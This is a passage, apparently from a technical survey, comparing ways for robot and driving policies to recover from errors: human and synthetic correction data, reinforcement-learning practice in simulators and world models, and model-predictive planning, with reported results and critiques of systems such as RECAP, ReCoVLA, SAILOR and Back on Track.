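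Several checks remove unsuitable segments. The direction v must be between 90 and 150 degrees from the expert's next movement, so that the return points partly the same way as the demonstration. If the hand deviated forwards along the expert's path, the recovery would teach the policy to move backwards where the expert moved forwards. The final generated image must also look more like the real image at the pivot than the image at the farthest point does, and it must meet a minimum similarity threshold.

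The recovery clips made up 8% of the data for a further round of training. Average success over three real tasks rose from 61.7% to 86.7%, with 20 trials per task before and after:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a basket | 80% | 90% |
| Pour water from a bottle | 50% | 95% |
| Hand a cola to a person | 55% | 75% |

No control policy received the same extra training without the recovery clips, and *XPACE* acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the clips from that of the extra training. The trials also began from ordinary starting positions, so they do not show how often the robot left its route and came back.

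*XPACE* describes its method as DAgger-style, but the off-route states come from a formula rather than from the policy's own mistakes, which makes the method closer to ALVINN in this respect. The method also covers only some kinds of error. The real video has to be able to continue once the hand returns, so nothing else in the scene may have changed. The method can therefore cover a misplaced hand but not a bottle that has fallen over.

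### The cost in human time

Five hours of data for a shirt-hanging robot is not much, but each new task requires its own data. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), operators collected 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds for folding a box and hanging a jacket, and developers retrained the policy from scratch after each round. Someone also has to watch the runs that need no correction. Because the corrections reflect one policy's mistakes, some may be of little use to its successor.

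The moment when an operator takes over from the policy can spoil the data. A robot hand has many joints, and the operator's fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's, so the hand jumps to match them. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) blends the operator's movements with the policy's instead of switching abruptly. Policies trained on the resulting corrections did 19% better on average, over three tasks, than policies trained on corrections from ordinary takeovers. The value of an hour of corrections therefore depends on how the operator takes over, and comparisons of methods by hours of data may partly measure the quality of the controls.

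Supporters answer that collecting recoveries takes less human effort over time. *DeMaVLA* reports that operators intervene less often as the policy improves, and uses the intervention rate to judge whether more data is needed. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes two other ways to save effort. ThriftyDAgger brings in a human only when a state appears new or risky, and Sirius gathers corrections while the robot is doing useful work. Synthetic recoveries need hardly any human time but cover fewer kinds of error.

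### Rare failures

As interventions become less frequent, they also provide fewer examples of the remaining failures. If a particular failure happens once in a thousand runs and each run takes a minute, collecting 20 examples would take about 20,000 runs, or 333 hours of watching. A policy with a thousand different failures, each that common, would fail in most runs, so the failures that remain in a good policy must be either few or each extremely rare. This view is hardest to defend when many extremely rare failures remain.

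One reply is that DAgger collects states roughly in proportion to how often the policy visits them, so the states it misses add little to the average loss. That is reasonable when failure means a robot drops a shirt on the floor, but much less so for a car, where minimising the average is the wrong goal because a single rare failure may kill someone.

Under RaC's first rule, the robot backs off to a familiar state before trying again. If backing off works for most ways of missing the collar, the policy does not need a separate solution for each one, and a few demonstrations of backing off may cover many failures that nobody recorded. This works only if a familiar state is within reach and the policy can recognise from an unfamiliar image that it should back off.

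Developers can also generate rare situations, as Bansal and colleagues did with collisions. A learned simulator is of limited help here because it needs examples of failure too. *XPACE* warns that a simulator trained only on successful demonstrations may show success even when the actions are wrong. Its developers therefore trained the simulator on a separate set of failed, slow and recovering runs, which someone had to record even though the policy never copied them.

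### When corrections conflict with demonstrations

A correction may contradict the original data. For example, a robot might be holding a hanger just outside a collar. In the demonstrations the expert moves forwards from there, while in the corrections an operator who has seen two failed attempts pulls back. If the policy sees only the current image, it is trained on two different actions for the same input. A network that averages them will hover, and one that picks at random may retreat when it should have gone on.

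In DAgger's guarantee, such conflicts raise ε_N, the error that remains even for the best available policy. More rounds of the same data cannot remove this error. The policy needs either more consistent corrections or an input that distinguishes the two situations, such as a record of earlier attempts.

Researchers differ in how they weight and filter recovery data. Bansal and colleagues gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the car would not learn to drive as if disturbed. *XPACE* limits its recoveries to 8% of the mixture. *DexHiL* (2026), which trains robot hands, instead gives human interventions extra weight, but it discards everything before the last takeover in a run. The approaches probably differ because developers can generate as many deviations as they want, whereas human interventions are scarce and occur where the policy actually failed. Hu and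 colleagues use a policy that can represent several distinct courses of action instead of averaging them, and they drop the robot's own part of any run that needed help.

These measures reduce contradictions but don't identify the better of two corrections. *OHP-RL* (2026) argues that a policy that imitates interventions is limited by their quality and coverage, and that an operator's correction may not be the best one available. If a rescue is successful but clumsy, a policy that imitates it copies the clumsiness too. To improve on the rescue, the policy would need to try alternatives and learn from their results, as in reinforcement learning.

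## The case for letting the agent practise

A developer can let the agent practise instead of collecting corrections from people. Supporters expect recovery to become part of the policy, so the finished agent needs no planner while it runs.

The agent can practise through reinforcement learning. It receives a numerical reward after each step, and training makes actions more probable if a high total reward followed them. Suppose the car practises in a simulator that gives one point for every second in the lane and none beside the kerb. Early in training the car often drifts to the kerb, and sometimes it happens to steer back towards the lane. Those runs earn more points than runs in which it scrapes along the kerb, so training makes the turn more likely in that position, without anyone having to know the right steering angle in advance.

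Many algorithms score an action by its advantage, which is the reward that followed the action, plus the value of the state it led to, minus the value of the state before it. A positive advantage means the result was better than the value function predicted.

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains the policy on states the policy itself visits, but it uses a score instead of an expert's labels. The drawback is that the agent needs many failed attempts and cannot learn a recovery it never tries.

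### Robots that fall and get up

The strongest evidence for this view comes from legged robots, which can fall thousands of times in a simulator without breaking anything. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one network to walk, get up after a fall and resume walking on Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid. The network has three hidden layers and no camera input. It receives the joint positions and velocities, the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, the previous action and the commanded walking velocity, and it outputs targets for 23 joints.

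During training, the reward depends on the robot's posture. If the torso is at least 0.9 metres high and roughly upright, the robot earns reward mainly for following the commanded velocity. Otherwise it earns

exp(−(h − 1.261)² / 0.5²)

where h is the height of the torso in metres. This is about 0.02 at a height of 0.3 metres, 0.59 at 0.9 metres and 1 at full standing height, so the robot gains from every partial rise. A second network adds reward for movements that resemble recorded human motion. To produce a variety of falls, Fu and colleagues started some runs in fallen or half-risen postures and abruptly changed the robot's velocity in others. They helped the robot up at first and withdrew the help as training went on.

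The finished policy receives no signal that the robot has fallen, and nothing switches it from a walking controller to a recovery controller. It got up from 96.80% of settled fallen positions. It also recovered from 96.96% of pushes, counting a recovery only if the robot resumed the commanded motion. Fu and colleagues then ran the same policy on the physical robot without further training. The robot walked and ran, and after falls it got up and carried on.

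Standing up is not always enough. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, describe an earlier humanoid that partly rose on grass slopes and snow, then fell again because its feet slipped or landed badly. They therefore define recovery as reaching a stance from which the robot can keep walking on that particular ground. Their training reward is

(1 − α) × reward for rising + α × reward for walking as commanded

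where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures progress towards such a stance. It depends on balance, foot slip, knee angles and downhill drift as well as on height. A robot that stands upright while sliding down a slope therefore has a lower α than one in the same posture on firm, flat ground. Xu and colleagues also favour starting postures whose chance of recovery varies most between terrains, because some postures are trivial everywhere and others are hopeless.

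By 2026, a single reactive policy could control a humanoid through a fall and get it walking again. But *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) still calls reliable recovery from falls and large disturbances an open challenge. Its policy for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid covers small ankle and hip corrections, recovery steps, controlled falls, and getting up using hands, elbows and knees.

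### Domain randomisation and Rapid Motor Adaptation

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so developers use domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's physical properties during training, hoping that the real values fall within the range. Fu and colleagues varied the mass of the robot's base by up to 3 kg in either direction, the mass of its limbs by up to 20%, and its centre of mass by up to 3 cm.

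A policy that must handle both ice and rubber without knowing which is underfoot tends to move too cautiously on both. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation, tested on a four-legged robot. The work is no longer current, but it clearly explains how a policy can infer changed dynamics from its own recent movements.

1. In the simulator, the developers know the friction, the load and its position, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. One network compresses these 17 numbers into eight, called z, and the walking policy receives z together with the state of the robot. Reinforcement learning trains both networks.
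2. A real robot cannot measure z directly, so another network learns to estimate it from the last half second of states and actions. This is possible because the same joint command produces a different movement on ice than on concrete.
3. While this second network is learning, the simulated robot walks using its imperfect estimates and stumbles. The simulator supplies the true z for each of these states, much as the expert does in DAgger.
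4. On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the estimate changes about ten times a second.

This slower network estimates the conditions but does not compare possible actions, so the robot adapts without planning. In one test, Kumar and colleagues covered the robot's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily sheet. It succeeded in 90% of runs. In one run they analysed, two components of the estimate changed when the robot began to slip and did not change back, while the rhythm of its steps roughly returned to normal.

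In simulation, the method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for domain randomisation alone and 76.2% for a policy that received the true z. The conditions varied slightly more widely than in training and changed more often during a run.

However, this robot never practised getting up, because each training run ended when its body dropped below 28 cm or tilted too far. On real ground, sudden drops on stairs and rocks that blocked several legs still caused some failures. Practice teaches an agent to recover only from mistakes that don't end the training run. The humanoid policies of 2026 can rise from the floor because their designers let training continue while they were down.

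### Practice on real robot arms

Folding laundry is harder to simulate than walking because cloth bends in complicated ways. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, therefore had its robots practise on real shirts, cardboard boxes and an espresso machine. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting VLA and its training method, RECAP, which repeats three steps.

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each run as a success or a failure. In some runs an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
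2. A value function learns from all the runs so far to predict how many steps remain before success. Failed runs receive a large penalty.
3. The value function gives the advantage of each recorded action, and the policy trains on all the data with an extra text input that marks the advantage as positive or negative. At run time this input is set to positive.

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps to fold a shirt. If the prediction falls to 320 after the robot takes 50 steps, it has dropped by 30 more than the steps taken, so the advantage is +30. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 420, the advantage is −70. The policy still trains on the slip, but as an example of a bad action.

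On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. In a longer demonstration, it made espresso for 13 hours.

These results combine practice with human corrections, so they also support the view that recoveries belong in the training data. In a smaller experiment, Amin and colleagues tested practice alone. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the starting policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs. Practice can therefore remove a specific mistake, but the experiment does not measure recovery, since the policy may have learned to avoid the mistake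 rather than undo it.

Attempts alone are not enough either. When Amin and colleagues trained on the same T-shirt and shorts data with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, the resulting policies struggled to improve on the starting policy.

The human effort is also considerable. For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with operator interventions. People judged the outcomes and reset the scene. The robot found new solutions mainly through randomness in its policy and through interventions. Amin and colleagues consider this way of exploring reasonable only if the policy already behaves sensibly.

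### A separate correction for each failure

Developers can avoid much of this effort by practising only the recoveries, in simulation. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, leave a VLA unchanged and train small residual policies, whose outputs are added to its actions. When a residual policy is active, the robot executes

action = VLA action + correction

limited to movements that the robot can make. Each residual policy deals with one category of failure, such as a can dropped near the bin.

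To find the categories, ReCoVLA ran the VLA in simulation and had a vision-language model analyse the failed runs. The same model chose relevant reward components from a small library of components that score progress in reaching, grasping, placing and closing. ReCoVLA then used reinforcement learning to train a residual policy for each category. On the physical robot, the vision-language model looks at five images taken 15 seconds apart, and the system activates a residual policy if the model recognises a known failure.

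The team ran 20 trials of each of three tasks: packing a toolbox, sorting vegetables and throwing away cans. In simulation, average success rose from 36.7% for the VLA alone to 66.7% with the residual policies. On the physical robot, the full system reached 61.7% with no further training. When the researchers substituted unfamiliar objects, such as a tomato for a pumpkin, the VLA alone succeeded in 10.0% of trials and the full system in 53.3%.

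The robot learned the corrective movements through practice here, but it still needs a separate model to detect the failure and choose the correction. This result therefore supports a weaker version of the case for practice than the humanoid policies do.

### Practice in a learned world model

A world model can replace both the real robot and a hand-built simulator. In the Dreamer family of methods, the agent collects some real experience and trains a model to predict how a compressed version of the state will change after each action. The policy then practises on rollouts inside the model. This differs from planning because the policy can act without the model after training.

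*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a VLA. Its world model generates video of what a robot arm's camera would show after each action. The VLA makes eight attempts in this world model from the same starting image and instruction, and a vision-language model marks each as a success or a failure. The advantage of an attempt is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the successes have an advantage of about +1.6 and the failures about −0.5. If all eight fail, the group contributes nothing to training, so the VLA has to succeed occasionally before it can learn.

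Sharma and colleagues then tested the policies on a real robot, with five blocks of ten trials for each policy and task. They compared practice in the world model with plain copying, with further copying of successful imagined attempts, and with practice in a conventional simulator:

| Task | Copying | Copying, with imagined successes | Practice in simulator | Practice in world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
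| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The second and last columns are the most informative to compare because both policies used rollouts from the same world model. Copying the successes barely helped, while reinforcement learning produced large gains on the two eggplant tasks. One reason may be that reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts.

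The comparison with the simulator is harder to interpret. The starting policies rarely finished the simulated tasks, so the researchers replaced the success-or-failure score with partial rewards. The gap may therefore reflect the change in rewards as well as the quality of the simulation.

Practice can start from any image close to the world model's training data, including one where a task has already gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues argue that this lets a policy learn to recover, but the trials in the table do not test recovery separately. In their study, extra practice starting from the test scene raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally fell.

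### What a cautious learner never tries

A world model is least reliable in states that the agent has rarely visited, and a policy can exploit its errors by learning actions that work only in the model. A common safeguard is to penalise the policy during practice for entering states where the model is uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the same cautious policy also collects the real data, it stays where the model is already accurate, so the model never learns what happens just outside that region. For the car, the model would stay inaccurate on the strip beside the kerb, where recovery has to begin.

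Their method, RECON, uses two policies. The main policy practises cautiously and is the only one used after training. The explorer helps to collect real data. Their rewards at each imagined step are

- main policy: D − 10U
- explorer: D + 10U × G

where D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's and U is the disagreement among several copies of the part of the model that predicts the next state. G estimates whether the main policy could get back to familiar behaviour from the place where the explorer's imagined run ends. To calculate it, RECON runs the main policy forward for several steps in the world model. The explorer therefore has a reason to visit the strip beside the kerb, where U and G are both high, but little reason to visit a distant field from which the car could not return. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps in short bursts.

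Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method whose final policy has the same cautious objective. On a simulated hopping robot, the two scored almost the same in normal conditions (909.1 for RECON and 905.8 for CMIL), but with a delay, RECON scored 596.2 and CMIL 408.5. The additional data therefore made the policy more robust.

Other gains are harder to interpret. In a maze task, a different disturbance cut RECON's success rate from 100% to 47% and CMIL's from 41.3% to 16%. Both policies lost more than half of their successes, so RECON's advantage came largely from solving the ordinary task better. On a hammering task with the same type of disturbance, RECON succeeded less often than CMIL (3.9% against 10.0%). All these experiments used simulation and three training runs per method.

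It is also somewhat circular to use a world model to judge whether the agent can return from states that the model predicts poorly. Chen and colleagues found that the model's estimates correlated strongly with actual returns, but they say better estimates are needed far from existing data.

### Simulator gaps and reward design

A policy that practises in an inaccurate environment may learn the wrong recovery. The simulator in the World-Gymnast experiment included digital copies of the real test scenes, yet the policy trained there succeeded in only 32% and 40% of the real eggplant trials. The policy trained in the world model did better on these tasks, but a world model may show an object moving in an impossible way, and the vision-language model may then mark the run as a success.

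Simulation does not have to be exact, however. Kumar and colleagues' robot never encountered sinking ground in training, but it walked on sand and mud without a failure in their trials. ReCoVLA's residual policies lost only five percentage points on average between simulation and the physical robot. Both systems only had to learn responses to a limited set of effects, such as a slipping foot or a dropped can, so the simulation did not have to reproduce every detail of the scene.

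Even in a perfect simulator, the reward can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues used their full reward from the start of training, the robot learned to stand still, because the penalties for moving its joints outweighed the reward for walking. They solved this by starting with small penalties and increasing them gradually.

ReCoVLA compares two ways of rewarding a residual policy. In one version, the policy earned all the rewards relevant to a failure at once. In the full version, it earned nothing for moving towards the target until it had grasped the object. This delay raised average success in simulation from 48.3% to 66.7%. Without it, a policy can improve its score by moving the gripper to the target without the object.

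Practice therefore still depends on human judgement, because developers no longer have to demonstrate the movements but must still define what counts as progress. A plausible measure, such as height, can leave out something that matters, as it did for the humanoids that stood up on a slope and fell again.

### Disturbances outside the training range

Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the situations a robot will meet, but their results suggest that a policy can still work when conditions differ modestly from training. The robot practised with loads of up to 6 kg, but in real tests it carried up to 12 kg, its own body weight, with a high success rate. This may be because a heavier load changes the forces needed but not the kind of movement.

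If every training run ends at the first large tilt, no run will include a fall down several steps, however widely the developers vary physical properties such as friction and mass. They would have to add such falls to training.

The same limit is explicit in ReCoVLA. If the vision-language model detects a failure outside the trained categories, no residual policy takes over and the VLA continues. To cover the new failure, Hu and colleagues have to reproduce it in simulation, assemble a reward and train another residual policy, none of which can happen during the trial in which the robot first needs it.

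## The case for planning the way back with a learned model

Practice covers only the failures that come up in training, but an agent that plans can, in principle, work out a recovery when it needs one. The car at the kerb could find the correct steering without a recording or earlier practice of it, provided its world model could predict what different turns of the wheel would do there.

In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) argue that robot arms can use a learned model to plan their recovery from mistakes. To recover, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and judge which are better. They argue that it can learn both from the original demonstrations and its own runs, without anyone demonstrating a correction. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) had already proposed planning at decision time, because policies learned by imitation failed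 quickly under small disturbances.

World models are appealing partly because they can learn from failure. A run in which the gripper misses a cup is a bad example for a policy to copy, but it accurately records what happens when a gripper closes beside a cup.

### Model-predictive control and the cross-entropy method

Most of these systems use model-predictive control, which repeats four steps:

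1. Observe the current state.
2. Search for a short sequence of actions whose predicted outcome scores well.
3. Carry out only the first action, or the first few.
4. Observe the new state and search again.

Suppose the car's model predicts that a turn of the wheel will move the car 30 centimetres away from the kerb, but the road is wet and the car moves only 20. The next plan starts from the car's real position, so it covers the remaining 10 centimetres. Frequent replanning makes up for some errors in the model without correcting the model. It does not help if the model is wrong about which way the car will go.

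The search is the difficult step. With only five possible actions at each step, a ten-step plan has almost ten million variants, and steering angles are continuous, so a computer cannot try them all. The cross-entropy method, or CEM, narrows the search by repeated sampling. For a single steering angle it might go as follows:

1. Start with a guess of 0 degrees and a wide spread, and draw six angles at random: −6, −2, 0, 3, 4 and 8.
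2. Run each angle through the world model and score the predicted result. If the best turn is about 5 degrees, the top three are 4, 3 and 8.
3. Set the new guess to the average of these three, which is 5 degrees, and the new spread to their standard deviation, about 2 degrees.
4. Draw new angles from this narrower range, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

A robot arm needs a sequence of joint or gripper movements, so each sample is a list of dozens of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

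Driving systems often generate a fixed set of paths, score them and take the best, which can still be poor if every path in the set is poor. *TOAD* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) instead uses CEM to search for new paths that an existing system's scorer rates more highly, adding 1.9 milliseconds to the underlying planner's running time. The result still depends on the scorer. With a world model, it also depends on the model's predictions, because the search can settle on an action that looks good only because the model is wrong.

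### SAILOR

Jain and colleagues do not make the planner invent a movement from nothing. SAILOR starts from a diffusion policy, a type of cloned policy that begins with random actions and gradually refines them into a plausible sequence. The policy proposes eight steps, and the planner looks for a correction Δ to add to them. It chooses the correction that maximises

R(z₀) + γR(z₁) + … + γ⁷R(z₇) + γ⁸V(z₈)

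where z₀ to z₈ are the compressed states that the world model predicts, R is a learned reward, V is a value function for everything after the eighth step, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for a little less. The search tries 256 corrections in each of six rounds, using a relative of CEM that gives better samples more weight. The robot carries out one corrected action and then plans again.

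The reward is learned rather than written by hand. The reward model learns to give high scores to states from the demonstrations and low scores to states from the robot's own runs, so it measures how expert-like a state looks. The world model trains on an equal mix of both kinds of data. V averages the outputs of several networks, with a penalty when they disagree, which discourages plans that end in unfamiliar states.

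On 12 simulated tasks, including opening a door and fitting a tool into a slot, SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. The gap was largest with few demonstrations. Jain and colleagues then gave the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations, up to 200 per task. Its success rate stopped improving at about 100 demonstrations and remained below SAILOR's.

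This comparison is reasonable if human time is the scarce resource. It is less informative about planning, because SAILOR also practised for between 100,000 and 500,000 simulator steps per task and the diffusion policy did not. At ten steps a second, 500,000 steps would take a real arm about 14 hours, not counting scene resets. SAILOR also periodically retrains its base policy to copy the planner's choices. Its performance fell when Jain and colleagues removed this stage, so some of its advantage comes from practice.

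They also tested recovery more directly by letting the base policy run until it failed, resetting the scene to a moment when failure was not yet certain, and giving control to SAILOR. In the examples they present, including one where the base policy narrowly missed hanging up a tool, SAILOR finished the task from that moment. The reward model's scores for the two runs began to differ at the point where the base policy went wrong.

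*Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, applies a similar approach to driving. It combines a diffusion policy with model-predictive control in a learned model, and searches for a correction when the policy begins to fail. On the driving benchmarks nuPlan and CARLA, the method consistently recovered from shifts that caused the base policy to fail. Its world and reward models learn from expert demonstrations, which rarely go near the kerb, so which errors the car can correct depends on how well those models extrapolate.

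### Back on Track

SAILOR plans at every step, while Crosby and colleagues plan only when a monitor signals that the policy is losing progress. They treat the policy as a black box that they can query but not retrain. Their main test uses π0.5, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, on the ten tasks of the LIBERO-Goal benchmark.

Their monitor and planner share one value function, which they call a liveness value. It runs from −1, at the goal, to +1, and follows the rule

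V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min(l(s), V(s′))

where s′ is the next state and l is −1 at the goal and +1 everywhere else. Every state in a failed run gets the value +1. In a successful run, the value about n steps before the end is 1 − 2γⁿ. If γ were 0.99, that would be +0.27 a hundred steps before success and −0.64 twenty steps before it. Similar states turn up in both successful and failed runs, and the network learns something like an average. A high value therefore means that success is either far off or unlikely.

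The monitor's threshold starts near +1, falls past 0.5 at frame 60 and is almost 0 by frame 120, which makes it more lenient while the arm starts moving. To reduce noise, the monitor averages the outputs of five networks over the last three frames. On four of the tasks, a fixed threshold of zero lowered the success rate by 8.5 percentage points, and using one network instead of five lowered it by 8.3 points.

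When the liveness value rises above the threshold, the planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to search for variations on the policy's next action chunk. The variations combine 13 patterns that account for 98% of the variation in recorded chunks, so the search covers smooth, familiar movements instead of random jerks. The planner leaves the policy's gripper command unchanged. A world model with 29.6 million parameters predicts the states each variation would lead to, and the planner selects the variations with the lowest total liveness value across those states. After a short correction, the policy resumes if the value is low enough. Otherwise, the planner runs again.

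In one run, the instruction was to open the middle drawer, but the policy reached for the top one. The monitor fired, the planner moved the gripper towards the lower drawers, and the policy then opened the middle drawer. Without the intervention, the policy opened the top drawer and put a bowl in it, which is a different task. The arm did not move clumsily, so a monitor that looked only for jerky or unsafe motion would probably have missed the error.

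Planning has to be quick enough for a moving arm. On the physical robot, one plan took 108 milliseconds and one policy query took 180. Together they produced four steps of movement, so the arm could take about 14 steps a second. The model's small size matters for speed, because systems that predict full video can need seconds for each intervention.

### Rescues and breakages

Crosby and colleagues ran each of 3,000 simulated trials twice, once with the planner and once without. Both runs had the same starting scene and random seed, so they were identical until the monitor fired. The planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It rescued 369 trials that the policy failed on its own, but caused failures in 102 that the policy completed on its own.

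These counts give two rates, which are not in the paper but follow from its figures. The policy alone failed in about 822 trials, so the planner rescued 45% of failures. It succeeded in about 2,178, so the planner broke 4.7% of successes. If p is the policy's own success rate and both rates stay constant, the planner stops paying for itself when

(1 − p) × 0.449 = p × 0.0468

which gives p ≈ 0.91. Above about 91%, there are so few failures left to rescue that the broken runs outnumber them. On the unmodified benchmark, where π0.5 succeeds 98.0% of the time, constant rates would mean a gain of 0.9 points and a loss of 4.6.

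However, the monitor fired less often on tasks that the policy did well. On turning on a stove, where the policy already succeeded in 98.0% of trials, the monitor fired in only 5 of 300, and the planner rescued one run and broke none. The 91% figure therefore describes what would happen if a monitor kept firing at the same rate as the policy improved.

A lower success rate doesn't guarantee that planning will help, either. When the task was to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the policy succeeded in 80.3% of trials. The planner made the results slightly worse, turning 9 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. The world model predicted successful grasps of the thin bottle that did not happen, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. When the task was to open the middle drawer, which the model predicted well, the planner rescued 86 of about 100 failures and caused 5 new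 ones.

The monitor worked better than the planner. It fired in 94% of the runs that would have failed, or about 773, and the planner rescued fewer than half of those. Eliminating the monitor's false alarms would have raised the success rate by 3.4 points, while rescuing every failing run it caught would have raised it by about 13 points.

Results on a physical robot were similar. The robot had to open a lunchbox by lifting a cloth lid, starting from an arm position up to 9 degrees away from the one in the demonstrations. A diffusion policy succeeded in 40% of 120 trials, and the same policy with the planner succeeded in 60% of 50. With so few trials, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 4 to 36 percentage points. The monitor did not trigger in 16 of the 50 trials, and all of those succeeded. It triggered in the other 34, of which 14 succeeded, so all 20 failures came after the monitor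 had detected a problem.

The planner's objective may matter as much as the accuracy of its predictions. Crosby and colleagues kept the world model and search the same but replaced the liveness value with a value function that estimates progress by sorting states into time steps. Average success on four tasks fell from 80.9% to 67.8%, barely above the 65.2% the policy achieved alone, and the planner caused about three times as many otherwise successful runs to fail.

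### Only the policy was out of distribution

Crosby and colleagues trained the monitor and the world model on 200 runs per task, with the same changes in arm pose and object position as in the test. The test was therefore out of distribution for the policy but not for the components that helped it recover. The same is true of the lunchbox experiment, which used the 120 trials of the policy alone as training data for the value function and the world model.

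The result therefore shows that a planner trained on a particular kind of problem can help a policy that was not trained on it. This is useful because robot companies increasingly sell access to policies without releasing their weights, and a customer could build such a planner from a few hundred runs. But the result does not show that planning can handle unexpected problems, since the developers had to know in advance what kind of problem to record.

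They also ran a limited test outside the recorded range, making one kind of change at a time 50% larger without altering the monitor or the world model. Each condition had 100 trials. With larger changes to the arm's pose, the planner raised average success on four tasks from 44.5% to 62.5%. With larger displacements of the objects, it raised average success from 62.5% to 74.0%. The planner helped in seven of the eight combinations of task and change. This is encouraging evidence of some extrapolation, but the test covered only larger versions of the same disturbances, not new kinds.

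A developer who has the policy's weights can also fine-tune it on the successful runs among the 200. Crosby and colleagues did this with π0.5 and tested it without a planner. Average success on the four tasks was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the original policy with the planner, so a purely reactive policy could get most of the benefit. Adding the planner to the fine-tuned policy raised the average only to 79.8%. Success on the drawer task rose from 81.0% to 95.3%, but success on a task that required putting a bowl in a drawer fell from 75.3% to 66.0%. The drop may be partly due to the value function, which still described the original policy, but Crosby and colleagues mainly blame the world model, since the monitor caught failures on that task just as well as before.

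Chen and colleagues, who use a second policy to explore recoverable states, separate how an agent uses its model from how it acquires one. Planning addresses only how the model is used. To acquire a model for the car, someone or something still has to drive near the kerb and record what happens.

### Steering back towards the demonstrations

A robot's half-trained policies can be an easy source of off-route experience for training a world model. In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) save copies of a diffusion policy at intervals during its training and let each one attempt the task. The early copies make many different mistakes. Sun and Song train a world model on these runs and the demonstrations, but train the policy on the demonstrations alone. Nobody has to label the runs as successes or failures.

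Their measure of trouble is also simpler than a liveness value. The policy's image encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, z, and the score is the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state:

δ(z) = ‖z − z_nearest‖²

While δ stays below a threshold, the policy acts normally. Above it, the system adjusts the actions as the policy generates them. The world model predicts where the partly refined action sequence would lead, and the system calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted δ. It then shifts the sequence in the direction that lowers δ. It does this only in the last few refinement steps, because predictions from nearly random actions are unreliable. This requires access to the policy's internals, which Crosby and colleagues' method does not need.

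Sun and Song tested the method with few demonstrations, in most tasks a fifth of the standard number. Their comparisons also show what happens when the policy copies the extra runs directly:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus all of the robot's runs | Plus its successful runs | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
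| Tool Hang | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

Copying all the runs made the policy worse on every task, but training a world model on the same runs made the combined system better. This is good evidence that a world model can use experience that would harm a copying policy. Copying only the successful runs was again a strong alternative, achieving a little more than half of the combined system's improvement when averaged over the five tasks.

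Two results deal more directly with recovery. In the Transport task, Sun and Song randomly disturbed the robot's actions, and their method lost less performance than the copying policies as the disturbances became more frequent. In another test, a physical robot had to place a cup on a saucer, and they started the arm with its wrist camera pointing away from both objects. The base policy kept moving in the wrong direction until a joint reached its limit. With the correction, the arm tilted the camera down until the objects came into view, and the policy completed the task. In a belt-fitting task, the correction raised success over 40 trials from 55% to 75%.

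As in *Back on Track*, the world model's training data included similar situations. Sun and Song had collected runs from deliberately unfamiliar starting positions for the cup task and from random starting positions for the belt task. They say the method corrects only short, local deviations, and its advantage on Tool Hang shrank as they added more demonstrations.

Closeness to the demonstrations is also an imperfect measure of success. A robot that opens the wrong drawer may pass through states that closely resemble demonstrations of another task. The liveness value can detect the lack of progress, but only because people or a simulator have labelled which runs succeeded. Conversely, a robot may be in an unusual position from which the policy would have finished anyway, and steering it back then wastes time.

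### Planning without a policy

All these systems plan for a second or so and rely on a policy for the rest of the task. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans all the way to the goal without a policy. Its main test is Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position on a table. The system learns from recordings of movement without rewards and receives a goal state at test time.

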